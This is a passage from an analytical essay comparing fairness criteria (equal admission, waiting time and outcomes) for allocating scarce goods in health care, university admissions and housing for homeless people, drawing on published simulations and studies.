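The death rate needs careful scaling. MAFE-Health uses aggregate rates, so the denominator counts each resident once per time step. Suppose two regions have 1,000 people each for 100 steps, and 20 people die in one and 40 in the other. The rates are about 0.02% and 0.04% per step. Twice as many people died in the second region, but the gap is only 0.02 percentage points. If 80% of people in one region and 70% in the other have insurance, that 10-point gap is 500 times as large, so a planner who added the two gaps would almost ignore the deaths. Lazri and colleagues rescaled the measures in their trade-off experiments. A real comparison would also have to adjust for age, because a region with older residents will have more deaths even with equally good care.

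A distorted measure can hide a delay, as it did in US kidney transplantation. Patients generally begin to build up waiting time when they start dialysis or their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute, and more waiting time gives them higher priority. For years, many laboratories used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients. One formula multiplied it by 1.159, so a patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got a result of almost 21 and did not yet qualify.

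In 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets national transplant policy, told hospitals to stop using race-based formulas. From January 2023 it also required them to identify Black candidates whom the formulas had delayed and to apply for the lost time to be restored. A check of waiting-time parity could have missed the problem, because the lost time came before the official wait began. Two patients could each have a recorded wait of three years even if one should have joined the list two years earlier. The correction does not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down.

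Removing race from a formula does not always help minority patients. In the diabetes data, a model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, and nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening that was likely to benefit them. The important criterion is whether the estimates match patients' actual health in each group.

Records of patients' health can also be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe risk scores that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the scores underestimated how sick Black patients were. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, and it underestimated diabetes in every group, particularly among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, some of whom may have seen doctors less often. Blood tests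 given to everyone in the survey revealed the error.

In health care, deaths and other health outcomes should come first, followed by waiting times among equally urgent patients. Equal treatment rates matter least, except for things nearly everyone needs, such as insurance.

### Universities

MAFE-Edu, the education simulation by Lazri and colleagues, compares two groups by admission rate, graduation rate and average salary. Graduation corresponds to repayment in lending, and salary helps measure what the degree was worth. Two groups could graduate at the same rate but earn different amounts, partly because the time students take to finish affects their job prospects in the simulation.

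A rejected applicant may get into another university, but rejection from a selective course can rule out a career. Waiting time matters less because most universities admit students once a year and everyone starts together. Most of the harm from dropping out falls on the student, who loses years and often ends up in debt. Measures of ability can also be distorted. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of entrance tests, which only some students can afford to retake after paid tutoring.

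Admissions also affect later applicants. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) models a college with places for 15% of its applicants. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but social bias lowers the disadvantaged group's chances of graduating. With a bias factor of 0.9, where 1 means no bias, someone who would otherwise have an 80% chance of graduating has a 72% chance.

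The model includes two theories of how this year's admissions affect next year's factor. If role models matter,

next factor = 0.7 + 0.3 × (disadvantaged group's admission rate / 15%)

If a stigma attaches to groups whose students do worse,

next factor = 0.7 + 0.3 × (disadvantaged group's graduation rate / advantaged group's graduation rate)

The factor cannot go above 1. Suppose it starts at 0.9 and 30% of applicants are disadvantaged. Each pair of figures below lists the disadvantaged group first.

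| Policy | Admitted | Graduate, if admitted | Next factor (role models) | Next factor (stigma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 8.6%, 17.7% | 86.1%, 91.1% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Equal admission rates | 15%, 15% | 83.3%, 92.5% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Equal graduation rates | 1.1%, 21.0% | 89.5%, 89.5% | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Equal graduation rates require the college to turn away almost everyone in the disadvantaged group. Doing so ends the bias if stigma causes it, but makes the bias much worse if role models matter. Equal admission rates reduce the bias under either theory, so they are the safer choice here for a college that doesn't know which theory is right.

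Equal admission rates also reduce the number of graduates only slightly, from 135.4 per 1,000 applicants with the same cut-off for everyone to 134.6. If role models matter, equal admission rates remove the bias, and the college has 138.8 graduates the next year, compared with 134.8 if it uses the same cut-off in both years.

Segal and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Over one round, colleges that gave more weight to the future seemed to give up some graduates for fairness, but over 150 rounds they had more graduates and were fairer. If stigma was the only influence, however, the college that looked ahead sometimes set a higher bar for disadvantaged applicants. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider this unfair whatever its later effects. The model also assumes that the college knows every applicant's true chance of graduating.

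### Housing for homeless people

If a housing agency rejects someone, that person may stay on the street, and a long wait there means more exposure to violence. Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and about 28,600 permanent housing places, many of them occupied. Agencies have used a survey that scores people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. People who score 8 or more get priority for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind of help. Those who score 4 to 7 are considered for short-term rent subsidies, and those who score lower get only services such as shelter.

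A 2018 report by the county's homelessness agency found that Black people made up 9% of residents and 40% of the homeless population, so they were almost seven times as likely as other residents to be homeless. The county gave housing to homeless people at nearly equal rates across racial groups. But Black residents of supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than its other residents, so admission parity had not produced equal outcomes.

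*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 63,764 people whom the county assessed between 2015 and 2019. It uses the first three years of data to estimate each person's chance of staying out of homelessness for two years with each kind of housing or with none. It tests its policy on the other two years.

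The policy gives each kind of housing a penalty that reflects its scarcity, then picks the option with the highest chance of success minus the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 20 points for supportive housing and 5 for a rent subsidy. Someone with a 50% chance of success without housing, 60% with a subsidy and 80% with supportive housing gets net scores of 50, 55 and 60, so she joins the queue for supportive housing. The policy can favour a group in allocation by lowering the group's penalties, or in outcomes by giving more weight to the group's chances of success.

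| Policy | No recorded return within two years |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Actual assignments | 59.46% |
| New policy without a fairness rule | 62.53% |
| Minority groups at least as likely as White people to get housing | 62.51% |
| Minority groups' outcomes at least as good as White people's | 62.53% |

The allocation rule reduced successes by only 2 per 10,000 people, and the outcome rule caused no measurable reduction. But both rules set a minimum for minority groups instead of requiring strict equality. The actual assignments in the test years already satisfied the outcome rule, so it is unsurprising that following it had so little effect. Satisfying that rule is compatible with worse results for Black residents of supportive housing, because the rule covers everyone assessed, including the majority who got no housing. Tang and colleagues also warn that equal allocation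 and equal outcomes generally conflict.

The results are estimates, since nobody can observe how a person would have done with different housing. The measure of success also counts a return to homelessness only when someone next uses a shelter, a safe haven or street outreach, so a person who left the county or stopped asking for help would count as a success.

In a separate simulation, the average wait for a rent subsidy was about 18 days, compared with 213 days historically. The average wait for each of two types of supportive housing was about 30 days, compared with 266 and 373 days. These short waits depend on keeping most people out of the queues. There was enough housing for about 23% of the people assessed, and the policy would tell nearly everyone else immediately that they would not get any. An agency that reported only the average wait would hide those rejections.

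*Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) studies homeless young people in 16 US communities. Its policy decides which queues each kind of housing serves, and staff then take people in order of arrival.

| Policy | Stable exits from homelessness | Average wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score rules | 63% | 182 |
| First come, first served | 66% | 143 |
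| Actual assignments | 73% | 157 |
| New policy without a fairness rule | 75% | 143 |
| New policy, worst-off racial group first | 76% | 143 |

A first-come, first-served policy gave everyone the same chance of each kind of housing, but Black youths had the worst results under it because people differ in what helps them. The fairest version of the new policy used separate queues by race and offered supportive housing to Black youths with middling scores. Under that version, the lowest success rate of any racial group was 76%. Applying the same rules to every race avoided the legal problems that racial queues raise but lowered that figure to 73%, which was still better than the 69% under the actual assignments.

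In housing, outcomes among everyone assessed deserve the most weight because they include people who were never housed. Allocation rates come next and are much easier to check.

### Four positions on choosing a criterion

People can agree on the answers to the four questions and still disagree about how to trade one person's loss against another's.

Some argue that if everyone has an equal claim to a good such as housing or education, each group should get the same share of it. Homelessness officials in Los Angeles have judged fairness this way. The main weakness of this approach is that the same good does not help everyone equally, as the diabetes screening and the first-come-first-served housing queue show. Supporters can reply that shares are easy to count, whereas benefits have to be predicted, often from records that past discrimination has distorted.

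Others would equalise outcomes, since people want housing or treatment for what it does for them. But a planner could make two regions' death rates equal by closing hospitals in the healthier one. Equality seems to count in favour of this change, even though it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several, and that the harm of closing hospitals outweighs it. A rule can also exclude levelling down by setting a minimum that every group must reach.

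Rahmattalabi and colleagues put the worst-off group first, an approach they trace to John Rawls's theory of justice. This rule never requires levelling down, because levelling down does nothing for the worst-off group. Applied strictly, though, it favours raising one group's success rate from 60% to 60.1% over raising another's from 70% to 90%. A milder version gives the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority. The conflict with total benefit is also smaller when the neediest people gain the most, as they tended to in both homelessness studies. A harder problem is that the best-off members of the worst-off group may get most of the help.

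A fourth position is to drop parity as a requirement and weigh the consequences. Sharad Goel and his co-authors defend it in several papers, including Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*. They propose choosing the policy with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × gaps in spending between groups

where λ is the importance people attach to equal spending. Parity becomes one good among others, which a planner can give up if it costs too much.

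Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the example of free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients of the public defender tend to live further from the courthouse than White clients, so their rides cost more. A policy that maximized court appearances on a budget of $80,000 would spend an average of $7.40 on each White client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. In a simulated city where Black residents live further away, the researchers estimated that the most efficient policy would produce 730 extra appearances and give Black residents about 30% of the rides, while giving them half would produce 710. Someone who prefers the equal split is willing to give up 20 appearances, or about one for each percentage point added to Black residents' share of the rides.

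This approach requires a lot of information. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) favours it in principle but lists estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people value as considerable practical challenges. Some people would also object to the trade-off itself because they believe a better average result does not justify treating patients differently by race. Parity rules involve trade-offs too, even if nobody calculates them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider the objection to differing treatment defensible but argue that its supporters should acknowledge what patients lose.

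### What people prefer

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to divide the rides in a city like the simulated one. Only 19% chose the most efficient policy. The most common choice was to give Black residents half the rides, matching their share of the population. Many people wanted to give them more, and the average was 55%. In their similar poll of 136 people, Democrats and Republicans both chose about 50% on average, with wide disagreement within each party.

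The polls suggest that most people will give up some efficiency for a more equal distribution, but the loss was small, at 20 court appearances out of 730. The respondents were also members of the public rather than people facing a court date.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues' housing study had an advisory board that included housing providers and formerly homeless people. The board thought a fair system should make special accommodations for historically disadvantaged groups, which goes further than equal allocation. Neither the polls nor the board's advice shows how people would rank a fair chance of approval against a shorter wait or a better outcome.

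The rankings below follow from the four questions. They would change if, for example, a lender's delays were costing many buyers their homes.

| Setting | Admission parity | Waiting-time parity | Default-rate parity or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer lending | First, among applicants whom a loan would probably help | Third, but higher for home purchases | Second overall; first for applicants near or below the borrower's break-even point |
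| Health care | Third for treatment, because need differs; higher for insurance | Second, among equally urgent patients | First: deaths and other health outcomes across the whole population |
| Universities | First, if admitted students have a good chance of graduating | Third, because most students start together | Second: graduation, with later salaries as a check |
| Housing for homeless people | Second, because most people get no housing | Third, and only alongside the share of people who never join a queue | First: returns to homelessness among everyone assessed |
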